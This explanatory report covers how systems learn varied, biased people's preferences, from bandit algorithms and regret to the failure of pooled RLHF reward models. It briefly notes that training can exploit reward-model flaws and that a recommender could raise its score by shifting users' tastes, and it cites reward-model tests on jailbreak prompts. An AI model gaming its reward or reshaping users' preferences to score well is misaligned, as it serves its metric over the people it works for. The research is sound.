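# Learning the preferences of varied and biased users through interaction

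## What does it mean to learn a population's preferences by interacting with it?

Learning preferences through interaction means inferring people's preferences from what they choose, rate and compare while using a system, and changing what the system offers as the evidence comes in. Film services, review sites and online shops have done this for years, and the developers of AI assistants now do it too. Such a system has to build its data from users' choices, which depend partly on what it showed them earlier.

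The theory comes from several fields. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, traces the study of repeated choice among options of unknown quality to a 1933 paper by Thompson. He gives medical trials as the original motive, since doctors want to learn which treatment works while harming as few patients as possible. In 1927, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone had proposed a way to turn paired judgments into measurements, and in 1952 Bradley and Terry published a formula for paired comparisons that AI developers still use. In 2014, Kremer, Mansour and Perry added a complication from economics, which is that the people whose choices produce the data have their own interests, and nobody can order them to try things for the sake of the data.

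### One round, step by step

A restaurant site, for example, shows an arriving user a list of restaurants or recommends just one. In this case, the user chooses where to eat. The user has dinner, and the evening goes well or badly. Afterward the site may collect a star rating or record a return visit, but quite often it gets no feedback. When the next user arrives, the site can draw on everything it has collected so far.

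*Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2021) formalizes this as a protocol. In each round, a *principal*, the platform that gathers the information, picks a message. A user arrives, reads the message, chooses an option and collects a reward, a number for how good the experience was. The principal observes the choice and the reward, but other users do not. The principal can recommend an option but cannot force the user to choose it. In this version it also cannot pay users, though other work allows payments.

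When a site recommends restaurants or films, each round reveals only the value of the chosen option. Someone who eats at the Thai place learns nothing about the Ethiopian place next door, and neither does the site. Other problems are easier because each round reveals more. In an example from Slivkins, a shop sells a song, and a customer who buys at one price would also have bought at any lower price, so a single sale is informative about several prices. An investor who buys one stock can see at the end of the day how all the others did.

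The protocol also makes a simplifying assumption, which is that the principal sees the reward itself. A real platform sees *feedback* (a choice, a rating or a comparison) and has to infer from it how well the option served the user. In the textbook example of a news site, the reward is 1 if the reader clicks on a headline and 0 otherwise. This makes the problem mathematically clean, but a click doesn't show whether the article was worth reading.

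### Who picks and who reports

It is easy to speak of "the user" as if one person did everything. Two roles are in play, and they can come apart.

Systems differ in who picks the option. A news site picks the headline, and the reader can only click or not. On a restaurant site, the user picks, though the site may make suggestions. A film service is in between, since it arranges the films on display and the subscriber chooses from them. Who picks determines whether the system can experiment. A news site can test a headline by showing it to some readers, but a restaurant site with no information about a new place has to wait until a user decides to go there.

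The other role is reporting on the experience, which is usually but not always done by the person who had it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude assistants, states in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that it engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection", among other tasks. Those workers' tastes may be quite different from those of the people who later use the product. Even when users are the ones asked to report, only some of them do.

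A chat assistant can generate two answers and ask a person which is better. Even a very large dataset of these judgments can reflect the preferences of people outside the population the system is meant to learn about.

### Utility and user types

*Utility* is a number that measures how well an option serves a particular user, where higher is better. It depends on the user as well as the option, since the same steakhouse can be a treat for one person and useless to another.

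To keep the problem manageable, theorists often sort users into *types*, where users of the same type have the same preferences over the options. *Bayesian Exploration with Heterogeneous Agents* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2019) uses vegans and meat-lovers as an example. In its model, a user's reward depends on the user's type, the option chosen, and the "state" of the world, such as how good each restaurant's kitchen is. The state is unknown at the start and stays the same from round to round, so one type's experience can be useful to another. For example, a meat-lover's report that a kitchen burns everything is also useful to a vegan.

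When there is more than one type of user, the best restaurant may depend on the user's type, so the system has to learn a rule that matches users to options instead of a single best option. It may or may not be able to see a user's type when they arrive.

Sorting users into types is convenient, but some models don't do it. *Incentivizing Exploration by Heterogeneous Users* (Chen, Frazier and Kempe, 2018) describes each option by a list of attributes and gives every user private weights on those attributes. If the options are restaurants, one diner might care mostly about price and another about noise. This report uses the term *heterogeneous preferences* in both cases.

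### Exploring, exploiting and counting the loss

The standard mathematical model is the *multi-armed bandit*. An algorithm faces a fixed set of options, called arms, over T rounds. Each arm has its own fixed but unknown distribution of rewards. In each round the algorithm picks one arm and observes its reward. The name refers to a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look identical but pay out differently.

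The gambler may pull a lever because it looks best on present information (*exploitation*), or to learn about it when another lever looks better (*exploration*). Exploration usually lowers the immediate reward but may lead to higher rewards later. A good bandit algorithm balances the two.

That works because the single decision-maker in the bandit model bears the losses from exploring and also gets the benefit. Immorlica and colleagues describe the problem that arises when users choose for themselves: the user who explores suffers all the downside, while the upside is spread over many future users. A *myopic* user picks what looks best for themselves now and ignores what later users could learn. *Incentivizing Exploration with Heterogeneous Value of Money* (2015) formally defines this as choosing the arm with the highest immediate expected reward. This behavior is reasonable, since a visitor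 in town for one night, for example, gains nothing from better recommendations next week.

Which option "looks best" depends on a person's beliefs, which start from a *prior*. The prior is the probabilities assigned to an option's possible values before anyone has tried it. For a restaurant, it might be based on the cuisine, the street, or the record of similar places. Much of the theory assumes that the prior is common knowledge, which is a strong assumption about diners.

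*Regret* measures how well the whole process is going. For a population with identical preferences, let μ* be the average reward of the best arm and μ(a_t) the average reward of the arm chosen in round t. Then

R(T) = T × μ* − [μ(a_1) + μ(a_2) + … + μ(a_T)].

Regret is the total value lost by not choosing the best arm from the start. When users differ, the fair comparison is with each user's own best option. Chen and colleagues make this comparison by subtracting the value each user got from the value that user could have had, then adding up the differences.

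Some regret is unavoidable because finding the best option takes trials, so the useful measure is how fast regret grows. If users keep losing the same amount on average in every round, regret grows in proportion to T and the system is not improving. If regret grows more slowly than T, it is *sublinear*, and the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. For example, if regret equals the square root of T, it totals 10 units after 100 rounds (0.1 per round) and 100 units after 10,000 rounds (0.01 per round). Immorlica, Mao and colleagues (2018), in *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure*, use sublinear regret as their standard for a platform with myopic consumers.

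### Comparisons and reward models

Ratings are hard to compare between people, since one person's four stars may be another's three. Many systems instead use a *pairwise comparison*, in which a person says which of two options they prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models. In response to a query about who the president of South Africa was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The person preferred the second answer, and the data point consists only of that preference.

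To get from such choices back to utilities, one needs an assumption about how the two are connected. The usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*. Write d for the utility of A minus the utility of B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

This S-shaped curve is the logistic function. When the utilities are equal, d is 0 and each option has a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives A a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of −1 gives 27%. People sometimes choose the worse option, more often when the options are close in utility. Fitting the model means finding the utilities that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

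The formula depends only on differences between utilities, so adding ten to every utility leaves each predicted choice unchanged. As Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons can therefore identify differences in reward but not its absolute level. A person who finds both answers excellent can produce the same data as someone who finds both dreadful.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, applies this to AI systems. Developers usually begin with a language model that has already learned from a large body of text and then from examples of good answers. They collect comparisons between pairs of the model's answers and use them to fit a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score, typically under the Bradley–Terry assumption. Then they train the language model to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from where it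 started, because training can exploit flaws in the reward model. Developers may collect all the comparisons before this training or gather more during it; *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls these offline and online RLHF, respectively. In bandit terms, each possible answer is an arm. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) stresses that the reward model approximates human preferences and that the true reward remains unobserved.

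### An example with two options

A small example will serve for much of what follows. There are two options, say two restaurants.

Option 1 has a fixed but unknown value, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so its expected value is 0.5. Option 2 is worth 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is 0.4. For example, option 1 could be an ordinary bistro of unknown quality, and option 2 an odd new restaurant that is either superb or not worth visiting.

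Each option gives the same value every time, so one visit is enough to learn it. At the start, everyone knows the probabilities but not the values, and learning one option's value reveals nothing about the other's. For now, all users have the same preferences. Slivkins uses an example of the same form, with two fixed rewards and a higher prior expectation for the first.

Regret is the total value users give up by not going to the best option. Suppose option 1 is actually worth 0.6 and option 2 is worth 1. If ten users all go to option 1, each gives up 0.4 and regret is 4. If a thousand do so, regret is 400. If only the first user goes to option 1 and everyone afterwards goes to option 2, regret stays at 0.4.

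Now suppose option 2 is worth 0. The second user tries it and gets nothing instead of the 0.6 available from option 1. Later users go back to option 1, so total regret stays at 0.6. The second user alone bears this loss, which comes from finding out what option 2 is worth.

### Three difficulties

Users differ, and averaging their preferences can hide this. Suppose one restaurant is worth 1 to half the population and 0 to the other half, while another is worth 0.5 to everyone. The averages are identical, but anyone who knew which half a diner belonged to would not treat the restaurants as equivalent. RLHF has the same problem. As *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) notes, real preference datasets pool the judgments of many people who may want different things, and a single reward model has to give each response one score for everyone.

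Feedback is biased, meaning that it differs systematically from how well an option served the user. Davey (2018), in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, an interview with the researcher Owain Evans, points out that human behaviour does not always reflect human values. Bias differs from noise, such as diners misjudging their evenings at random, which averages out over enough ratings. If a charming host leads every diner to add a star, the average stays one star too high however many ratings are collected.

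Myopic users choose the option that looks best given the information they have, and Slivkins warns that one that looks worse based on little evidence may never be explored, even if it is better.

These difficulties also make each other worse. People choose what they expect to like, so an option's ratings come mostly from people it already suited. Slivkins, quoted by Microsoft Research in *Incentivizing information explorers (when they’d really rather exploit)*, used himself as an example, saying that the people who will rate a new Steven Seagal film are mainly "a fairly small (and weird) population of fans". Their ratings may be sincere, but they are a poor guide to what everyone else would think of the film, and other people won't watch it and add the ratings that would correct this bias.

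## Why do people's preferences differ, and which differences should a learner keep?

Suppose two diners eat at the same bistro on the same evening, and one gives it five stars while the other gives it two. The second diner may be allergic to wheat, and the bistro serves mostly bread and tarts. She may have skipped the main course because a friend told her, wrongly, that the kitchen had failed an inspection. She may just dislike rich food. Or she may have meant to tap the fourth star and hit the second.

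These are examples of four causes of disagreement: circumstances and needs, beliefs and information, tastes and values, and error. They differ in what would end the disagreement. Without the allergy, the second diner would have enjoyed the tart. If she had seen the real inspection report, she would have stayed for the main course. If she had entered her rating again, she would have tapped the right star. If no change of this kind would bring her rating closer to the first diner's, they differ in taste. The site receives two stars in every case, but each case calls for a different response.

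### Circumstances and needs

A software engineer fixing live code and a student new to programming can ask the same question and need different explanations. Gârbacea (2026) gives this example in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, as well as one of a doctor and a patient who both want health information. In both examples, each person would probably want the other's answer if they were in the other's position.

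A learner should keep such differences and give different answers. But it should tie the differences to the situation as well as the person, because one person's needs also change. Someone who asks three curt questions while running for a train may not want short answers at other times. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research in which hunger and arousal change how impatient people are and how they weigh risks.

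Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, argued that economists should treat nearly all apparent differences in taste as differences in circumstances. They proposed that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". In their theory, people use goods, time and skill to produce the things they actually want, such as the enjoyment of music. The cost of producing a unit of enjoyment, which they call its shadow price, differs between people even when they face the same shop prices.

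Stigler and Becker argue that past experience can change what people choose without changing their tastes. Someone who grew up with string quartets gets more out of an hour's listening than someone with the same tastes but less practice. She needs less time to get the same enjoyment, so she chooses more of it. Stigler and Becker call this accumulated practice consumption capital. Heroin has the opposite effect, since each use reduces the user's capacity for later euphoria. The user then needs more heroin to reach the same euphoria, and if his demand for euphoria barely falls in response, his heroin use grows even as his euphoria declines.

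They explain habit as a way to save on searching. Imagine a shopper who finds a good price and then keeps returning to the same seller while the deal slowly gets worse. If a search costs C, the good costs p, and the price rises by a fraction δ with each purchase, the cheapest plan is to search once every

r = √(2C / (δp))

purchases. With a search cost of $10, a price of $20 and a rise of 1% per purchase, r is 10. A restaurant site that recorded ten visits in a row might take them as a sign of devotion, when the diner was only avoiding the trouble of looking elsewhere.

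The rival view is that experience changes the taste itself. Stigler and Becker quote the economist Alfred Marshall, who thought that hearing good music strengthens the taste for it. Similarly, in models of habit formation, today's enjoyment depends on past consumption. Under both views, listening leads to more listening, so it is hard to tell from a listening record which is right. Stigler and Becker concede that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof" and ask readers to judge it by its usefulness.

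Choice experiments are harder to explain as a result of practice. According to Kanwal and Tran, people who have chosen between two things often come to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, especially if their initial preference was weak. But a single choice gives hardly any practice in enjoying either thing. Still, the rival theories all suggest that a recommender should keep track of what users have already tried, because it affects what will suit them next.

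### Beliefs and information

Stigler and Becker point out that berries are not food to someone who doesn't know whether they are poisonous. Two hungry walkers with the same tastes may therefore treat the same bush differently if only one knows the berries are safe. In their theory, advertising also changes what buyers believe they will get from a product, correctly or not, without changing their tastes. John Kenneth Galbraith, their main opponent on this point, held that advertising creates the desires themselves.

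Trust, for example, is a belief that can be mistaken for a preference. Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, measured it by asking people whether they assume that others have only the best intentions. In preparatory work, the answers strongly predicted behavior in trust games played for real money. A player who refuses to give money to a stranger may be no more selfish than one who gives it, and may just expect to get nothing back.

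A difference in belief may vanish once two people have the same information, so a learner should supply that information before drawing conclusions about their tastes. For example, someone who didn't know who South Africa's president was could easily have preferred the outdated answer "Jacob Zuma". Training on that choice would teach an assistant to repeat the mistake.

But some disagreements that look factual persist even when people know the same facts. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. Malaya gained independence in 1957, then joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. Two people who know this history can still disagree about which event the question refers to.

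### Tastes and values

Falk and colleagues' Global Preference Survey isolates taste better than most surveys, though not perfectly. In 2012, they worked with the polling company Gallup to question nationally representative samples in 76 countries, about 80,000 people in total. To measure patience, interviewers offered a hypothetical choice between money today and a larger sum in a year, then raised or lowered the later sum over five rounds to find where the person would switch. The researchers adjusted the sums to each country's median household income so that the stakes would be similar in Haiti and Japan. Other questions covered risk taking, altruism, returning favors and punishing unfairness. The researchers had picked the questions that best predicted choices in experiments with real incentives.

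Differences between countries' average preferences accounted for only about 10% of the total variation, ranging from 7.0% for punishing unfairness to 13.5% for patience. The rest was variation among people in the same country.

Some of that remainder is error, because careless answers make people look more different from their compatriots than they are. Falk and colleagues estimate that if people's answers on two occasions correlated at only 0.33, the true between-country share would be about three times as large. A more typical correlation of 0.5 would double the share, raising it to 27% for patience. Even then, a system that sorted users into types by nationality would miss most of the variation.

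This doesn't refute Stigler and Becker, since people in the same country also differ in wealth, schooling and health. Twin studies offer a tighter comparison. Identical twins share all their DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar environments, any extra resemblance between identical twins comes from their genes. The simplest estimate of the share of variation due to genes is

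2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins).

Correlations of 0.5 and 0.3 would give 40%.

In *The Heritability of Economic Preferences*, Kettlewell, Tymula and Yoo (2023) had 401 identical and 159 fraternal pairs of Australian twins choose between sure payments and lotteries, and between sooner and later payments, for real money. They also pooled earlier studies, in which genes explained 25% of the variation in risk aversion and experiences not shared with the twin explained 68%. The 68% includes error, because careless answers also make twins look different. When Kettlewell and colleagues estimated error separately in their own data, genes explained 36–48% of the variation in risk aversion and the family environment explained another 8–15%.

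The results for patience were less stable. In the preferred model, genes explained none of the variation and the siblings' shared environment explained 33%, but without a correction for risk attitudes, the shared-environment effect appeared as a genetic one. Heritability estimates for risk attitudes also vary widely, from about 20% in *Genetic Variation in Preferences for Giving and Risk Taking* (2009) to 57% in *Heritability of attitude toward economic risk*, so none of these percentages is very reliable.

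Genetic differences in risk attitudes are hard for a theory of shared tastes to explain, but they don't refute it. Stigler and Becker could reply that genes affect people's abilities, and so what they find easy or hard. Falk and colleagues found that in almost every country, people who considered themselves good at math were more patient and more willing to take risks, which is consistent with this reply.

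Values also affect what people want from AI systems. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,500 participants from 75 countries, then had them talk to 21 language models on topics of their choice. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated every answer on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". In the survey, most participants agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness mattered, with average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They were far more divided on the importance of value alignment, which averaged 54 with a standard deviation of 26. The participants were all English-speaking crowdworkers, so the full range of opinion is probably wider.

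One bereaved person who asks a chatbot for help may want comfort that draws on their faith, while another may want a secular answer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) uses this example to introduce a study of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers that differed in whether they reflected religious and traditional values or secular ones, and in whether they focused on self-expression or on economic and physical security. Every combination had substantial support in every country. Neither bereaved person is mistaken or missing information, so a learner should keep this difference.

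To learn how people's preferences differ, a learner has to offer options that reveal the difference. Zhang and colleagues found that the English answers of 21 language models matched only 41% of participants' preferences. When they drew four answers from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included one with traditional values. Asking for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

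### Error

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a test of whether people's preferences stay consistent. Ten raters compared pairs of AI answers, then repeated the task three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". In some of the remaining cases, they may have switched only to "about the same", and ten people is a tiny sample, but preferences this unstable are an unreliable basis for personalization.

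A learner should not keep differences that come from error, because nobody benefits when a system tailors later answers to an accidental choice. In the twin studies, error that researchers did not model looked like individuality. Repeating questions helps with random slips, but systematic errors are harder to tell from preferences. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on the "much better" judgments, which made the data cleaner but also discarded mild preferences that were real.

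### When the question creates the preference

Raters may reverse a judgment because they had no settled preference to report, not because they made a mistake. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often choose a bet with a good chance of a modest prize over one with a small chance of a bigger prize, yet put a higher price on the second bet. Neither response is clearly the error. Drawing on this research, Kanwal and Tran describe preferences as often assembled in the moment from framing, comparisons and context. In one experiment, people favored a medical treatment more when they heard about survival instead of mortality, although the probabilities were identical.

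PRISM gives similar reason for caution. After each conversation, participants rated how much various qualities had mattered in their choice of model. These ratings correlated only weakly with what the same people had called important in the survey. Kirk and colleagues note that the conversations, the models or the task design may explain the gap.

Stigler and Becker compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. Some preferences are very durable. A committed vegan will turn down steak however a waiter describes it. A choice between two similar paragraphs is much more likely to depend on how the question is worded, which fits the finding that raters were less consistent on "slightly better" judgments. A learner can ask the same question in several ways and give more weight to the preferences that stay the same.

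### Different favorites, same acceptable answers

People who prefer different answers may still find each other's choice acceptable. Pairwise comparisons can't show this, so Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysian raters to accept or reject each of three AI-written answers separately, with three raters per prompt. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two of the answers were each accepted by a majority.

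That figure mainly shows that the raters were easy to satisfy, not that several viewpoints coexist. They accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have passed the same test. The case for distinct cultural viewpoints depends on the reasons the raters wrote down.

Which differences a learner should keep depends partly on which answers users accept. If two users have different favorites but both accept a third answer, giving them both that answer leaves each only slightly worse off. If each rejects the other's favorite and no other answer satisfies both, they need different answers.

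### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that an AI system meant for broad use should not aim to satisfy preferences at all, partly because preferences can be incomplete. Someone choosing between a career in law and one in music may find neither better. If the two were exactly equal, an extra $100 a year in the law job would make the person prefer law, and usually it doesn't. Giving each career a single utility number can't represent this, because either the numbers are equal or one is higher. Li, in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (2026), cites a study in which about half the participants made choices inconsistent with standard models of rational preference. Li adds that people sometimes adapt their preferences to constrained circumstances and stop wanting what they can't have.

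Preferences also change, and the system that learns them may cause the change. Kanwal and Tran give the example of YouTube recommendations turning a casual listener into an obsessed fan over a weekend. This undermines regret as a measure of success, because a restaurant site might reduce regret by the same amount whether it finds each diner a better restaurant or persuades diners to love the bistro it already recommends.

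Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have the people affected by each system negotiate standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and align the system with those standards. A good assistant would not make its users easier to please just to raise its score.

The objection is strongest for general-purpose assistants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves allow for learning a reward in narrow tasks where people are willing to weigh their values on one scale, as they usually are when picking a restaurant. Agreed standards don't remove the need to learn what people want, because setting them still requires consulting the same varied population. People's views on a good assistant will also reflect needs, beliefs, tastes and errors, and Li warns that the results may depend on which communities have the means to take part. Gârbacea proposes a compromise where everyone gets the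 same safety limits and personal preferences decide the rest. That works well for tone and level of detail, but people also disagree about where the limits should be.

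## What goes wrong when one model is fitted to everyone?

A standard reward model gives each answer one score, so it reduces every disagreement among raters to a single ranking. Developers rarely choose the rule for doing this, which usually follows from the formula that turns comparisons into scores. That rule can rank two answers in the wrong order even with unlimited data and sincere raters.

Suppose an assistant can answer recipe questions in two ways. Answer A is just the recipe, while answer B adds a list of allergens and substitutes. For 70% of users, A is better by 1 unit of utility, because the list is tedious. The other 30% have allergies in the family, and for them B is better by 4. The average utility of A minus that of B is

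0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5,

so if everyone has to get the same answer, B is better on average.

Now the developer asks randomly chosen users which answer they prefer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, users without allergies pick A 73.1% of the time and users with allergies pick it 1.8% of the time. The pooled share for A is

0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018 ≈ 0.517.

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes scores A about 0.07 above B. An assistant trained to maximize this score will then leave out the allergens for everyone. Collecting more votes would only give a more precise estimate of A's 51.7% share of the votes.

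This happens because the logistic curve levels off as the utility gap between two options grows. A gap of 1 moves a user's choices 23 percentage points away from an even split, and a gap of 4 moves them 48 points, only about twice as far. No gap can move them more than 50 points. Even if B were better by 40 for the allergic users, A would still win 51.2% of the comparisons.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) uses an example of this form and also shows that, under simplifying assumptions, the pooled fit is a weighted average of users' preferences. A user's weight is the average of p(1 − p) over the pairs of answers, where p is the probability that the user picks A. On the recipe pair, p(1 − p) is 0.197 for a user without allergies and 0.018 for a user with them, so the people with the most at stake count about an eleventh as much.

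But votes don't directly measure how much a choice matters to the user. In the Bradley–Terry model, a score gap of 4 means that she picks B about 98 times in 100. She might do that because allergens can put her child in the hospital, or because she reads carefully and rarely taps the wrong button. The case against the pooled fit is strongest where consistent choices come from strong needs.

### Pooling as a Borda count

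In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects feedback but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is. They worked out which rule the standard fit uses to rank many options when there is hidden context. If the developer compares pairs chosen uniformly at random, the fitted scores rank the options by their *Borda count*, the average probability that an option beats another. In elections, the Borda count gives a candidate points for every rival that a voter ranks lower.

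One example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. The developer asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most customers are well off and would rather see something else. Training on their answers therefore removes the information, even though it is only a small nuisance to them and poorer students need it to work out how to afford college.

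Pooling can also be harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted model ranks options by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent across options and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each option. This condition might roughly hold for a choice among similar fonts, but it doesn't hold for the recipes, because people differ much more over the allergen list than over the recipe itself.

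With three or more options, a single model can rank a bland option highest even when others have higher average utility. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, imagine three equally common types of user and summaries of three lengths. The first type values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second type reverses these values, and the third values medium at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium. But users prefer medium in 50.3% of comparisons with either alternative, so the pooled fit ranks it highest.

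The ranking also depends on which answers the developer compares. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, the winner changes when an answer that is nobody's favorite rises from 2% to 4% of the answers sampled. To see how common such reversals might be, they estimated utilities for 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option appeared could change the Borda ranking on 306 questions and the top option on 136.

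Sometimes no set of scores fits the votes. If three equal groups rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No single scale can represent these preferences, because they form a cycle. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show that a reward model that makes finer distinctions between answers can encounter more of these cycles. A coarser model that can't distinguish A from C avoids the cycle by giving them the same score, but it fits badly for other reasons. In experiments on synthetic data and on real preferences over jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the overall fit was often best at an intermediate level of detail.

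Developers can create hidden context with their own instructions. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on this data and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on the harmlessness half scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of the prompts, compared with 52.4% for the model trained on the helpfulness half and 25.1% for the model trained on both.

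Distributional preference learning addresses this problem by estimating a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide spread suggests that raters judged the answer by different standards. When answers were ranked by the low end of the spread, the best version scored the harmful answer higher for only 13.4% of the prompts, while its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. Ranking by the low end makes sense for safety, where one serious objection should count for a lot. It would be a poor way to recommend films, since any film that some people hate would rank low.

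### Why raters might misreport

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people can gain by lying under a Borda count. Suppose 55 raters prefer A to B to C, and 45 prefer B to A to C. If everyone is honest, A wins 55% of its comparisons with B and all of those with C, for an average of 77.5%. B averages 72.5%, so A comes first.

Now the 45 raters pretend to like C, an answer that nobody wanted, more than A. A's share against C drops to 55%, which brings its average down to 55%. B, the 45 raters' favorite, still averages 72.5%, so it now wins.

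This shows that the incentive exists, but it doesn't show that raters act on it. A paid rater who labels a few hundred pairs for a company has little influence over the result and may never use the product. An organized group of users with a political or commercial goal would have more reason to act on the incentive.

### What anonymous votes leave out

A better algorithm can't fix the recipe example if all it has is anonymous comparisons between A and B. If everyone in a different population preferred A by 0.07, they would also choose A 51.7% of the time, but A would be better on average. The two populations produce the same data, so any method that gives one fixed answer will be wrong about one of them. Siththaranjan et al. and Shirali et al. prove general versions of this result.

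Shirali and colleagues argue that a single model should still maximize average utility across user types. Comparisons don't reveal absolute levels of utility, so a rule for combining people's utilities should give the same ranking when a constant is added to all of one type's utilities. Suppose one type values A at 3 and B at 2, while another values A at 1 and B at 4. A rule that maximizes the utility of the worst-off type selects B, which gives everyone at least 2. Adding 10 to both of the second type's utilities changes none of its choices, but the rule now selects A. The average utility of B is 1 higher than that of A in both cases.

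They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the types' utilities pass this test. The average is the weighted sum that counts everyone equally. They add that the choice is ultimately social and political, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

To estimate the average, the developer needs to know something about who answered. Even knowing that two votes came from the same person helps. In the recipe example, someone who has picked B once will pick it again about 70% of the time. If everyone shared the same mild preference for A, the figure would be 48%. Shirali and colleagues use such paired votes to estimate how much users disagree, then partly correct the fit.

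They also ask what a developer could do with a vote from every user type on every pair of answers. They focus on direct methods, which train the language model on comparisons without first building a reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). Training minimizes a *loss*, a formula that measures how badly the model fits the data. A loss is *consistent* if, with enough data, minimizing it leads to the model that is best for the average user.

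A consistent loss does exist, but it relies on unanimous votes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that a unanimous panel chose A rather than B are e raised to the sum of the members' utility gaps (A's utility minus B's). Suppose a panel has seven users without allergies, who each prefer A by 1, and three with allergies, who each prefer B by 4. The sum is 7 × 1 − 3 × 4 = −5, so 99.3% of unanimous panels correctly choose B. But only about one such panel in 10,000 is unanimous.

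Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three user types, any consistent loss of this direct kind must leave out every comparison on which the types disagree. The alternative is to train a reward model for each type, average their scores, and use the averages to label the training data. This uses all the comparisons but takes more computing and storage.

One experiment tested the unanimous-vote loss on Llama 3 8B, a small language model, with three simulated user types who wanted long, short or medium-length text. The reward model matched the true average on 93.9% of test cases, up from 89.6% with ordinary pooling. For DPO, the match rate rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. To get enough data, the researchers resampled the simulated votes on each pair until all three types agreed, which would be very expensive with real people.

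### The sign estimator

Instead of using information about raters, Aouad and colleagues assume that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the population average, so that for everyone who likes an answer more than average, someone else likes it less by the same amount. The flattening of strong preferences then affects both sides equally and cancels out, so whichever answer in a pair wins more than half of the votes also has the higher average utility.

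The standard fit doesn't use this, because it is designed to reproduce the exact percentages. The *sign estimator* counts only how often the answer the model ranks higher is the one the rater chose. A model maximizes this count by ranking the majority's choice higher on each pair, regardless of the majority's size.

The sign estimator would still choose A in the recipe example. The gap is 1.5 above the average of −0.5 for users without allergies and 3.5 below it for users with allergies, which is far from symmetric. The method therefore doesn't help when a minority has much more at stake than the majority, as with the Pell Grant.

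The sign estimator did better than the standard fit in a simulation where the symmetry assumption didn't hold. Aouad and colleagues took 200 "digital twins", each built from a real person's answers to about 500 questions, and had a language model estimate which chatbot answers each twin would prefer. With 200,000 comparisons, the standard fit disagreed with the population's average preference on roughly 13% of pairs, and the sign estimator on less than 8%. But the twins' preferences differed only mildly, by an average of 10 percentage points between two twins, and no human rated the answers. The sign estimator also improves slowly with more data. Its theoretical error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes about eight times as many.

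*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) studies, without assuming symmetry, how far a method can fall short of the best average utility in the worst case. Nash learning from human feedback, which selects a mix of answers that no other mix beats in pairwise votes, has the best guarantee. RLHF has a worse one, and its shortfall has no limit if the developer doesn't draw the comparison pairs independently. Nash learning limits the shortfall but doesn't eliminate it, and it would also choose A in the recipe example.

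### Remedies and the data they need

The most direct remedy is to stop using one score for everyone. A developer can train a separate reward model for each cluster of similar raters, alternating between assigning raters to clusters and fitting a model to each cluster. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* instead infers a hidden variable for each user and feeds it to a shared reward model. These methods generally need several votes from each rater and a record of who cast them, which datasets such as PRISM provide.

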